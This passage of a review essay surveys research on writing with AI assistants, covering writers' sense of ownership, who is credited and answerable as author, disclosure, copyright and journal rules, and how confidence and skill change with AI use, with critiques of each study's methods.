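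In the second study, Carson and colleagues also had 250 UK participants rate their own works on items such as "It contains love". The measure draws on research on handmade goods, which buyers find more attractive partly because they believe the goods contain the maker's love. Solo works averaged 5.60 and AI-assisted works 3.92, a bigger gap than for effort, uniqueness, quality or how much the work would sell for. People who reported a bigger difference in love between their two works also tended to report a bigger difference in authenticity. In a statistical model, love ratings accounted for about 55% of the authenticity gap.

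Such a model can't show that a lack of love causes a lack of authenticity. The third study was meant to test this directly, with 200 people. Before rating their solo work, half of them read about the passion that goes into creating things and described the parts of the work they had felt passionate about. The other half read about how routine creative work can be and described the parts they had felt indifferent to. Ratings of love averaged 5.97 in the first group and 5.64 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance, and ratings of authenticity barely differed. Carson and colleagues suggest that love for something one has made alone may be hard to change. Another possibility is that people are expressing the same overall opinion of the work when they rate love and authenticity.

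The bigger limitation is that participants chose which works to make with AI. In the UK study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or do-it-yourself project as their solo work, but only 25 chose one as their AI-assisted work. If people make the things they love by hand and use AI for the rest, AI-assisted works will contain less love even if AI has no effect on anyone's feelings. Carson and colleagues relied on memory because they doubted that a laboratory task would matter enough to participants to produce such feelings. That is a reasonable worry about the short experiments too.

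### Designs that keep the writer typing

If ownership depends on control, knowledge and investment, software can protect it by leaving the words to the writer. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) tested two writing assistants with 401 people, who spent at least 15 minutes writing about things they were grateful for. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that only asked questions, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby, whenever the writer requested help or stopped typing for 20 seconds. The other half had an assistant that, after a one-second pause, suggested words and sentences the writer could accept with the Tab key.

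The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of how much the text felt like their own. When they divided ownership between "me" and "AI" on a slider, those who got only questions gave themselves a larger share than the other group did. The type of assistance explained about 2% of the variation in the slider answers. Among people with the autocomplete version, those who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership and less control.

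People sometimes overlooked the questions, and they rated the autocomplete version as easier to use. That version also improved their mood more. Because everyone had some kind of AI help, the experiment can't show whether people who answered the questions felt as much ownership as people writing alone.

AI assistants can also give feedback as comments. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that attaches the model's feedback to the exact words it concerns, like a margin comment in a shared document. Its users made more targeted revisions and felt more control and ownership than people who got feedback in a chat window, but they also had to put in more mental effort. By the theory's account, that effort contributes to the sense of ownership, because it is one of the ways people invest themselves in a text.

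Designers can also ask writers to put more effort into the prompt. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) builds on evidence that people feel more ownership of a story when they write a longer prompt for it. Lou and colleagues note that this benefit levelled off once the prompt was nearly as long as the story, when prompting saves little writing.

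Personalization takes less effort but has given mixed results. *AI Personalization Paradox* reports that personalized AI reduced people's autonomy and ownership when they wrote about something they had read, whereas style matching had the opposite effect in *Who Owns the Text?*. Personalization can mean imitating how someone writes or anticipating what they want to argue. Writers might feel that a sentence in their own style is theirs, but that software has taken something from them when it works out their argument.

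### A loss, or an accurate report?

It is tempting to treat every fall in ownership as damage. But someone who wrote 70% of a proposal should perhaps feel less ownership of it than someone who wrote all of it. On this view the ratings are an accurate report, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. Assisted writers contribute less to the text.
2. Their ownership ratings fall because they contributed less, and by a fitting amount.
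3. Feeling less ownership of something one contributed less to is not a harm in itself.

If all three premises are true, software that makes writers feel more ownership without increasing their contribution makes people's beliefs less accurate. The best evidence for the second premise comes from Gero and colleagues, who found that ownership fell furthest where the AI supplied the most text and ideas. The finding that people who accepted more autocomplete suggestions felt less ownership is also consistent with it.

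Several other results do not fit, at least if contribution is measured in words. In *Who Owns the Text?*, people with personalized suggestions took about five percentage points more of their text from the model, yet felt more ownership. Carson and colleagues asked how central AI had been to each AI-assisted work, and the answers explained less than 2% of the variation in authenticity. The authenticity gap between solo and AI-assisted works also remained after they controlled for how much effort people thought they had put in.

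A tool's appearance may also affect writers' sense of ownership. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* compared three writing tools that had identical functions but looked like a conversational partner, a panel of controls, or a magic wand. Each of the 18 writers interviewed used one of the tools, and the conversational version led people to emphasize the ideas that the AI had contributed. If appearance can change how writers see the AI's contribution, their ratings can't depend only on what the writer and the AI each did.

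Defenders of the accurate-report reading can answer that decisions count as contributions too. The novelist who directed the illustrations contributed the story and the vision, so their sense of ownership may be accurate. This reply can explain most of the survey results from Wei and colleagues, but it is harder to reconcile with *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a study of AI-generated apps for changing habits. People felt the most ownership of an app when the software had tailored it to a profile they supplied, and giving them a way to help design it lowered their sense of ownership. *Vibe Interventions* attributes this to people feeling ownership of what they recognize as fitting them, whether or not they worked on it. Although the study looked at apps rather than essays, the same idea would explain why writers feel more ownership of sentences in their own style.

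The loss reading has its own premises:

1. Ownership supports things that matter, such as care over the text, responsibility for it, and pride in it.
2. These decline because the feeling declines, and not only because the person did less.
3. The time saved and any improvement in the text do not make up for the decline.

The most relevant evidence for the first two premises comes from outside essay writing. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of goals that a language model had written for them. Ownership accounted for 32% of the effect of a goal's authorship on whether people later acted on it. This estimate comes from the same kind of statistical model that Carson and colleagues used, so it is suggestive at best. The respondent who felt no responsibility for a codebase they didn't understand is an example of what the loss would look like, but their lack of understanding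 alone might explain their attitude.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the text. Few people lose much by not feeling attached to an email that reschedules a meeting. But a groom who says that his ChatGPT vows don't feel like his own may be accurately reporting that he didn't write them, and not having written them may be what he has lost. The two readings can both be true in his case, because the accurate-report reading is about whether he is right that the vows aren't his own, and the loss reading is about whether it matters that they don't feel like his own.

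Researchers could separate these questions better than existing studies do by giving every writer the same suggestions and telling a random half that the assistant had learned their style. Wei and colleagues propose similar work on the effects of perceived and actual personalization. If the writers who were told the suggestions were personalized felt more ownership while accepting the same amount of text, their ratings would reflect more than how much they had contributed. If they also checked facts more carefully, or defended the argument better a week later, the feeling would matter in its own right. If only the feeling changed, the case that writers lose something when they feel less ownership would be weaker.

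Researchers could also check the ratings against software logs of which words the model supplied, although contribution is hard to measure even then. Bui and colleagues cite a collection of 1,445 sessions with an older model, GPT-3, in which writers accepted 72% of the suggestions they asked for but still produced 73% of the final text. *AI Personalization Paradox* had people rate the AI's contribution to the ideas, the organization and the wording separately, which would let researchers see which of these their sense of ownership follows. Comparing the ratings with the logs would also show whether people underrate or overrate their own part. Both errors seem possible, since people sometimes feel little ownership of an AI-written text and still put their name to it, which researchers call the AI ghostwriter effect.

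Tracking ownership ratings over time would also help explain why they are low. If low ratings are accurate reports, they should stay low as long as the AI supplies the same share of the words and ideas. If they come from the strangeness of a new tool, they should rise even when the writer contributes no more than before. The gardener example also suggests that writers who reread, correct and answer questions about an AI-assisted text for a year will come to feel that it is theirs. The experiments with writing assistants described here can't show which of these happens, because they measured ownership around short tasks, and several used GPT-4o or older models.

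## Authorship: who signs, who takes credit and who answers for a text

Declared authorship, meaning whom a text publicly names as its author, differs from psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. People can sign a text that doesn't feel like theirs, and they can feel that a text is theirs when someone else's name is on it. The word "author" also covers at least four things: choosing the words, holding the position they express, getting the credit, and answering for the text if someone challenges it. All four usually apply to a person who writes alone, but often only some of them apply to a person who writes with an AI assistant.

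### Four meanings of "author"

The sociologist Erving Goffman drew part of this distinction for conversation. In his terms, as summarized in Gill's *Footing* (2023), the animator speaks the words, the author selects them, and the principal is the one whose ideas or feelings they express. Gill's example is a patient who tells her doctor that her children worry about a blood transfusion she once had and keep asking whether she has had an AIDS test. She speaks the words but presents the question and the worry as her children's, which lets her raise the subject of a test without seeming anxious herself.

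Goffman's roles leave open who deserves credit for the words and who must answer for them. Both matter a great deal in science, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has written a definition that covers them. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to its data.
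2. They drafted the text or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone properly investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Writing the text counts for little here. A researcher who never wrote a sentence can qualify as an author by reviewing the draft critically, while a medical writer who drafted every sentence but did nothing else gets only an acknowledgement. A chatbot can't qualify because it can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

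Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility should decide who counts as an author. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, argue that ChatGPT is not an author because it cannot assert or promise anything, has no beliefs or intentions, and cannot take responsibility for its texts. Levy (2024) denies that authorship requires responsibility, and points out that AI systems already do work that would earn a human authorship. Part of the dispute is about what "author" means, since a model can choose the words of a paper even if nobody could sensibly ask it to answer for them.

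### The AI ghostwriter effect

The first experiments on how people sign AI-written text used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, the first run in July 2022, before ChatGPT was public. In that study, 30 people each produced four postcards to a friend, as if they were visiting New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of a GPT-3 postcard, chose one of three GPT-3 postcards, and received one that they could not change. They then uploaded each postcard to a blog-style website, where they could type anything in the author field.

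Participants also rated "To whom should this text belong?" on a scale from "me" to "AI". They placed all three kinds of AI-written postcard much closer to "AI" than the one they had written themselves, with no significant differences among the three. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 people named the AI as an author or co-author. Draxler and colleagues called this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. Their question is arguably more about rights than feelings, so the mismatch may be between what people think is fair and what they put in the byline.

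Half the participants used a model trained further on samples of their own writing, while the other half used the ordinary model but believed it had been trained this way. The two groups' answers to the question did not differ detectably, although groups of 15 are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

In the second study, in December 2022, 96 people each received two finished postcards. GPT-3 had written both, but participants believed that one was by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time the author field was a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and the participant's own name. Of the 96 people, 71 credited the AI and 79 credited the supposed human.

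Most people credited the AI when the form offered that option. The finding that writers usually leave AI uncredited is based on the first study, and the design of a form may affect bylines as much as writers' feelings about the text do. The two studies also differed in other ways. For example, the instructions in the second explicitly introduced the AI as a ghostwriter.

People felt slightly more strongly that the text belonged to the ghostwriter when they believed the ghostwriter was human (d = 0.21). Draxler and colleagues also report that participants credited the human ghostwriter significantly more often. That result is less reliable because their test statistic of 31.92 is too large for these counts. If the test compares each person's two answers, a difference of eight people can produce a statistic of at most 8.

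Participants who thought a human ghostwriter should get credit mentioned hurt feelings and intellectual property. Several who wouldn't credit the AI called it a tool, and one said that nobody declares the use of Word or Google Docs. In both conditions, people who attributed more of the text to the ghostwriter were only slightly more likely to name them (correlations of 0.24 and 0.26).

### What later work has changed

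A later paper, *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025), reviews studies in which writers were far less likely to acknowledge AI than human collaborators. It also shows that the decision to disclose depends on whether the text feels like the writer's own, whether the AI supplied ideas or only checked spelling, whether readers could detect the AI use anyway, and how harshly writers expect readers to judge them.

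Answers to the survey by Wei and colleagues suggest that the lack of a credit to AI is poor evidence of how a writer feels about a text, though the respondents may not be typical. One would readily say that AI had generated almost all of a piece of work, because saying nothing would mean taking too much credit. Another was proud of their work but careful about mentioning AI because of the stigma. Respondents who were cautiously open to disclosure generally preferred to describe how they had used AI, and worried that a simple label would make people think they had done nothing.

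Writers may also fail to mention AI because they have forgotten what it did. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences, mixed with new ones, and asked where each idea and sentence had come from.

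Participants had the most trouble remembering who had produced what when they had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. If the chatbot had helped with an idea and the participant had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly remembering the source of the idea were 95% lower than if the participant had done both alone. Zindulka and colleagues estimated that, for items participants recognized, they truly remembered the source of the idea about 39% of the time and the source of the sentence about 62% of the time. When they didn't remember, they guessed, and tended to credit themselves with ideas and the chatbot with sentences.

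In Draxler and colleagues' study of the ghostwriter effect, participants filled in the author field straight after making the postcard, so they knew what the AI had done. A writer who fills in a disclosure form a month after finishing a report may claim the AI's ideas in good faith. The memory study tested people only once, after a single session, so it can't show whether they get better or worse at keeping track as they use AI more.

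Public opinion about who wrote a machine's text has changed less than the technology. *Revisiting computer authorship* (2026) compares 500 people surveyed in 2017–18 with 200 others surveyed in 2024–25. Both groups read a short article about Finnish elections, signed "Valtteri", and then learned that Valtteri was a bot. At that point 45% of the earlier group and 38% of the later group named the bot as the author, a difference that could be due to chance. After learning which research team had built the bot, 18% of the earlier group and 7% of the later group named the team, and the share who thought it impossible to assign an author rose from 27% to 38%. Most respondents in both surveys were highly educated. No human worked with the bot on the article, so the results apply only loosely to co-written text.

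### Four cases

Which of the four meanings of authorship go together depends on the kind of text. In the table, a "position" is whatever the text presents someone as thinking or feeling.

| Text | Who chose the words | Whose position it is | Who gets the credit | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician's speech by a speechwriter | Mostly the speechwriter | The politician's | The politician | The politician |
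| A signed postcard written by AI | The model | The sender's, if what it describes is true | The sender | The sender |
| Rie Kudan's novel | Kudan, except for some AI-written lines | The characters' | Kudan | Kudan |
| A report drafted by an agent and approved by a manager | The agent | Possibly nobody's | The manager | The manager and their employer |

Politicians use speechwriters because they lack the time or skill to write every speech themselves, and audiences mostly know this. The politician still decides which policies to defend. If a journalist asks where a figure in a speech came from, the person who chose it may remember why they did.

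A postcard is more personal. The recipient of an AI-written postcard probably assumes that the sender chose the words and had the experiences they describe, whereas the recipient of a printed greeting card can see that the signer did not choose its words. Draxler and colleagues' participants had not made the trip, so the sights and moods in the postcards were not theirs, even when they chose the words themselves.

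Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, a leading Japanese literary award, in January 2024 for a novel published in English as *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. She told reporters that about 5% of the text came verbatim from generative AI, and later said she had used it for the replies of a chatbot in the story. Novelists routinely write lines that express views they don't hold, so the main question about Kudan is whether she deserves the credit. Her claim looks strong, because she decided that the story needed a chatbot, chose which replies to keep and wrote the rest.

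The manager's claim to the report is the weakest of the four, even if nobody else has a better one. A manager who only approves the report and accepts accountability meets two of ICMJE's four criteria. One who also framed the question, checked the evidence and removed the weak arguments would meet all four without typing a sentence. Cao (2026) proposes a similar test in *What Makes Creation Human?*, based on whether a person's own judgement and reasons shaped the work as it developed. Someone who writes many prompts and picks the best output may not pass, because they may only be choosing among directions the system offered.

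A full log of who did what would help apply such a test, but it wouldn't settle who should answer for the report. As *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues, responsibility for a harmful judgement that AI helped shape depends on the obligations and norms of the workplace.

### Rules about credit and copyright

Publishers' rules make the human author responsible for the whole text and keep AI out of the byline. *Nature* adopted such rules in early 2023 because authorship carries accountability that AI tools cannot take on, while *Science* announced a ban on AI-generated text, according to Social Science Space's *Should ChatGPT Be Listed as an Academic Author* (2023). ICMJE (2026), which added a section on AI to its recommendations in January, asks authors to report AI help with writing in the acknowledgements and AI help with data analysis in the methods section. Some writers want to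 advertise that they worked without AI, and in 2025 the Authors Guild, a US writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books.

Copyright law gives writers a reason to emphasize their own contribution. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. Creatively rearranging or modifying the output can be enough, but writing prompts is not. A work can still be protected if the writer used AI as an aid or included some AI-generated material in a larger human work. Kudan's novel would therefore have a much stronger claim to copyright under US law than the manager's report.

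Medical journals define authorship mainly by accountability, while copyright law defines it by who determined the expression, so a person can be an author under one definition but not the other. A scientist who designs a study, has a model draft the paper and then reviews the draft critically could be a full author under ICMJE's criteria, yet might hold no US copyright in many of its sentences.

### Signing without being able to answer

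Some philosophers argue that AI assistance reduces the credit writers deserve without relieving them of blame, a view that *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) attributes to Porsdam Mann and colleagues. Readers can fairly blame the person who published an AI-assisted article for a serious error in it, but that person doesn't deserve all the praise if the article is brilliant. Cao concludes that writers risk losing out in both cases.

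The evidence on how people assign blame is mixed. Cao cites an experiment in which the more help a human writer had received, the less credit and responsibility people gave the writer for the text. But only 36% of the 190 mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) assigned an AI system any fault in at least one scenario. Those scenarios involved harms such as deleted files, so jurors might treat a misleading report differently. A tribunal likewise rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements.

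Answering for a text involves more than taking the blame for it. Cao describes authorship as a position from which a person can defend the work, respond to challenges, correct or retract it, and bear the consequences. Someone who signs texts that don't feel like theirs might gradually lose the ability to do most of these things. Suppose an analyst signs an AI-drafted report every week. At first they check the sources and question the conclusions. Each report that passes without complaint gives them less reason to check the next, and after a year they may only open the file before signing it. They would still take the blame for a mistake, but they couldn't explain how it got there and might not notice it in the first place.

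The long-term premise of this argument is untested. Zindulka and colleagues show that within a week people lose track of what the AI contributed, and one of Wei and colleagues' respondents felt no responsibility for an AI-written codebase, as the argument predicts. Neither result shows that the problem grows with repetition. People who have to answer for several bad reports might become more careful. Long before AI, executives signed letters their assistants had written, and they did not obviously become unaccountable.

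The right remedy depends on whether the problem is a lack of ownership or a lack of knowledge. A politician who rehearses a speechwriter's text for a week can defend it well, even if they wrote little of it. If the problem is a lack of knowledge, an employer could keep its staff answerable by having them explain a report's main claims before signing it. If people check carefully only what they regard as their own, that rule would help less, because staff could learn the claims well enough to repeat them without caring whether they were true.

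## Self-efficacy: confidence in writing without help

Writing self-efficacy is a person's confidence that they can complete a writing task without help, such as whether an analyst who signs AI-drafted reports every week believes they could still write one alone. It differs from skill, since people can underrate or overrate themselves. It also depends on the task, so someone can be sure of their emails and doubtful about grant proposals. *Generative AI-assisted learning and perceived academic performance in higher education* divides it further, into beliefs about generating ideas, following writing conventions and regulating one's own work. A student who plans every essay alone but has a chatbot fix the grammar might lose confidence only in their grammar.

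Trust in the assistant is the belief that it will reliably help with the task. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, the act of depending on the output. The two often go together, but a student who doubts a chatbot's facts may still paste in its paragraph when a deadline is close.

### How confidence and trust could feed each other

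A writer who loses a little confidence, or comes to trust the assistant a little more, has a reason to delegate more of the writing, and so practises less. Their skill may then slip, and they have fewer successes of their own, which Bandura considered the strongest source of self-efficacy. With less confidence, they delegate more. Each fluent draft also gives them another reason to trust the assistant, because writing has no answer key that would help them spot a mediocre paragraph.

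According to *Unravelling the relationship between self-efficacy and self-regulated strategies in GenAI-assisted writing*, polished AI suggestions can also raise learners' confidence by giving them an experience of success, provided they can write prompts that get useful output.

Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, tested the two main links by surveying 387 Chinese Language and Literature undergraduates four times over an academic year about their confidence in creative writing and their reliance on AI for it. Some students may always be both less confident and more reliant, so Du and Yu used a statistical model that separates each student's usual level from changes around that level.

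When a student's confidence dropped below its usual level, their reliance on AI tended to be higher at the next survey (standardized coefficient −0.276). Higher reliance was only weakly linked to lower confidence at the next survey (−0.085), and that link could be due to chance. Du and Yu calculated that they had only a 53% probability of detecting an effect that small, so they can't rule one out.

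A rough calculation from these estimates suggests that the loop is weak. If confidence fell by one standard deviation, reliance would be about 0.28 standard deviations higher at the next survey, which would lower confidence by only about a further 0.02 standard deviations at the survey after that (0.276 × 0.085). The loop could be stronger over several years, or for people whose jobs let them delegate nearly everything.

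### Ratings at every prompt

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of confidence and trust during AI-assisted writing. In the study, 302 native English speakers had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 in a chat panel beside the text editor. All had used a language model in the past month, and the writers of the best 10% of essays were paid double.

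Before starting, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete academic writing tasks on their own, and how much they trusted language models to support them. They rated both again, for the essay at hand, before sending each new prompt and once at the end. The software locked the editor and the chat until they answered.

Participants sent 4.67 prompts on average. From one turn to the next, their confidence fell by an average of 0.16 points and their trust rose by 0.14. In a statistical model that allowed people to start at different levels and change at different rates, confidence fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111. At these modeled rates, confidence would fall and trust would rise by about half a point each over a session of average length.

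Park and colleagues also sorted participants by how their ratings moved, counting a change of 2 points or more as meaningful.

| Pattern | What the ratings did | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stayed within 1 point of the start | 56.6% | 76.5% |
| Decrease | Ended at least 2 points lower | 27.5% | 1.0% |
| Recovery | Fell at least 2 points, then came back to within 1 | 10.9% | 5.3% |
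| Increase | Ended at least 2 points higher | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| Reversion | Rose at least 2 points, then came back to within 1 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

More than half of the participants kept roughly the confidence they started with, while about a quarter lost at least 2 points. The average decline doesn't show this difference.

The decline in confidence may partly reflect how it was measured. Participants in the three largest confidence groups started at about 6 on average, and a rating of 6 on a 7-point scale cannot rise by 2 points. Participants whose trust increased had started at 4.00 on average, compared with 5.96 for those whose trust was stable. The trends in both confidence and trust may partly be extreme ratings drifting towards the middle. The confidence question also changed after the first rating, from academic writing in general to this particular essay, so some participants may have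 lost confidence when they saw the topic.

The biggest limitation of Park and colleagues' study is that no group wrote without the assistant. People may lose confidence partway through any timed essay, so the study can't show how much of the drop came from using AI.

Park and colleagues found that people who trusted the assistant more lost less confidence, which suggests that rising trust did not simply displace confidence. Confidence fell by about 0.08 points per turn for a person whose trust was one point above average, compared with 0.115 for a person with average trust. People with high trust may see the assistant more as a resource than a rival, but we can't conclude from the data that trust protected anyone.

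### Asking for edits and asking for feedback

Two of the researchers classified the participants' 1,410 prompts by purpose. About 26% were requests for a draft or part of one, 22% for edits, 16% for information, 13% for ideas and 7% for a review. For edits, participants typically asked the model to polish the text, and for a review, they typically gave it the essay so far and asked for its opinion.

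People whose confidence fell used a larger share of their requests to ask for edits than people whose confidence was stable. They were also more likely to ask for edits right after asking for a draft or other edits. People whose confidence recovered used a larger share of their requests to ask for reviews than those whose confidence fell and stayed down.

Essays by people whose confidence fell also shared more wording and ideas with the model's replies than essays by people whose confidence stayed stable. The stable group felt the strongest ownership, followed by the recovery group and then the group whose confidence fell. The stable group also felt more in control than the other two groups.

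Park and colleagues suggest that someone who asks for direct edits lets the model decide what to change, while someone who asks for feedback still has to decide. They also suggest that people lose confidence by comparing themselves with a model that produces polished text in seconds. Both ideas are plausible, but a writer's confidence could easily affect what they ask for instead. People may ask the model to fix an essay because they feel stuck, and they may be more willing to hear an opinion of their draft when they are starting to feel better about it. Participants' confidence was lower around editing requests than around requests for ideas, information or reviews, which fits either explanation.

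All of these results are associations within one session, in which the median participant spent about 23 minutes writing. They can't show whether someone who lost 2 points of confidence was still less confident the next morning. The recovery group contained only 33 people, and GPT-4.1 is older than the models people use now.

A stronger test would randomly assign some people to get only edits and others only feedback. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared help at different stages of writing, but its pilot had only 13 people, of whom two got help with ideas, five with sentences, four with both and two with neither.

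### Confidence with the assistant or without it

Surveys of students often find that AI use goes with higher confidence. *Generative AI-Assisted Academic Writing Experience and University Students' Academic Self-Efficacy* (Han, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,128 students in eastern China and found a strong positive association between experience of writing with AI and general academic self-efficacy. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), students who depended more on AI also reported higher self-efficacy, though the link was weaker among those who knew more about AI.

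These surveys questioned students only once, so they can't show whether AI use raised confidence or confident students were more likely to use AI. The students may also have been rating how well they write with AI. Someone who has submitted ten good essays with AI help may honestly say that they are good at essays, even if that is true only when they use the assistant. Park and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by including the words "on your own" in their question.

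### When the assistant is taken away

Ratings measure what people believe they can do, so some researchers have tested their performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In each, the researchers randomly gave some people a GPT-5 assistant for the first part of a set of problems, then removed it without warning. Everyone then tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

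The table shows the average share of the final three problems that people solved and skipped.

| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

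The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. Weaker participants were therefore more likely to stay in the AI group. In the second experiment, which used an unaided test at the start instead, the gap in solved problems shrank to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

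In the reading experiment, participants answered five practice questions for a US college entrance exam with or without the AI assistant, then three more without it. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because that is too little time to read the passage. Participants who had used the assistant solved fewer of the last three questions and skipped more of them, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

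Results also varied with how people used the assistant. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had similar scores at the start, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may already have been losing interest.

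### How much of this applies to writing

None of these problems involved writing. Some of the effect could carry over, since writing from sources involves close reading and skipping a question resembles abandoning a difficult paragraph. But each problem had one right answer, which Liu and colleagues had given to the assistant, and a participant could get it by typing a single word. A writer who receives a draft still has to decide whether it matches what they mean. Writers also usually have a reason to finish, such as a grade or a waiting client, whereas these participants lost nothing by skipping.

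The best evidence on writing itself points to a gain in skill. In an experiment reported in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 2,238 people first took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, some practised alone, and some did not practise. Finally, everyone rewrote another letter without AI.

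People who practised with AI wrote better letters than those who practised alone (d = 0.38), and the advantage remained a day later (d = 0.41), although they had put in less effort. GPT-4o did the main scoring, but human judges choosing whom to interview also preferred the AI group's letters slightly more often. In another experiment, people who only read one AI-rewritten letter did as well as people who practised with the tool.

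Lira and colleagues think the tool worked by providing a good example. If so, the two sets of experiments may have had different results because a finished letter shows how to write one, while the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to solve it. The test also rewarded the same five principles the tool had applied, so it can't show whether people would get better at constructing an argument, where the finished text reveals less about how the writer arrived at it.

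Motivation may suffer even when skill improves. Fortune (2025) describes four experiments in which about 3,500 people did workplace writing tasks such as drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Those who used ChatGPT for one task and then wrote the next alone reported an 11% decline in intrinsic motivation and a 20% increase in boredom after the switch. Liu and colleagues found that people give up more readily and perform worse, and the first finding therefore probably applies to writing better than the second. Both findings are short-term, and Lira and colleagues' participants used AI only once.

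### Four ways an effect could last or fade

Repeated use could strengthen or weaken these effects, depending on how it changes the writer. Writers may practise less, for example, and the effect on their skill could remain after they stop using the assistant. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's publication, reports that students with on-demand AI help practised less and learned less.

Writers' attitudes to AI may affect how much they keep practising. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI as a rival reported putting more effort into maintaining their skills. Those who saw it mainly as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but their answers suggested a greater risk of losing skills. Writers who strongly felt both ways reported high productivity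 and high skill maintenance. The survey relied on writers' memories of their own effort, so it can't show whose writing got worse.

Less practice does not always mean less skill. In Lira and colleagues' experiment, people who practised alone did no better a day later than people who had not practised. A few minutes of unguided rewriting may teach very little, and a journalist with twenty years' experience may lose little by doing less of it. A student who has not yet learned to build an argument would probably lose more.

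A loss of confidence could last even if skill doesn't change, because people who avoid writing alone never discover that they can. Improving doesn't necessarily restore confidence either. Lira and colleagues found that people who had practised with AI wrote better letters but did not rate their own skill any higher. But confidence can also return quickly. A tenth of Park and colleagues' participants lost and regained it within half an hour, and one successful unaided essay might restore it for someone who has relied on AI for months.

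Early effects could also fade as writers learn better strategies, such as when to ignore suggestions or how to draft on their own before asking for comments. But strategies that save effort are easier to learn than strategies that preserve skill. Most people in the second fractions experiment settled on asking for answers within minutes. Park and colleagues' participants had all used language models recently, and their confidence still fell on average, so basic familiarity does not seem to be enough to prevent the drop.

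Finally, writers could change their standards for what counts as their own. Someone who at first claims only the sentences they composed might, a year later, also claim any sentence they asked for and approved. Their ownership ratings would then rise even though they contributed no more than before. Writers could also come to take "on my own" to mean without a colleague but with their usual assistant. Researchers call this response shift, and it would make an effect seem to fade in questionnaires while the writer's unaided work stayed the same or got worse.

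Liu and colleagues describe a related change in how long people expect a task to take. Once someone is used to getting a draft in seconds, spending an hour on two paragraphs may feel like failure, even if it always took them that long. They would then have a new reason to doubt themselves and delegate the next piece to AI, without having lost any skill.

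## Lasting effects: what studies over weeks and months have found

People can change what they mean by their answers, so questionnaires alone can't show whether an effect lasts. Better evidence comes from studies that bring people back days or months later, preferably to write without the assistant, but few researchers have done this. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) names only two other studies that tested whether people retained what they had learned with AI. One is the cover-letter experiment by Lira and colleagues, which tested people after a day, and the other is a programming study that tested them after a week.

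Newer experiments still tend to test people soon after they use the assistant. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants lost access to the AI and immediately answered questions about the task they had just finished. Some of their gains carried over, and the researchers found no sign that using AI had harmed anyone's later performance. They avoided calling this learning because participants did no new task. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), participants took a recall survey about three days after writing two professional texts. Everyone had an AI chat assistant for both texts, and the researchers removed only some extra panels that had helped one of the two groups plan the first text, so the experiment can't show what people could do without AI.

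### Ideas after five days with ChatGPT

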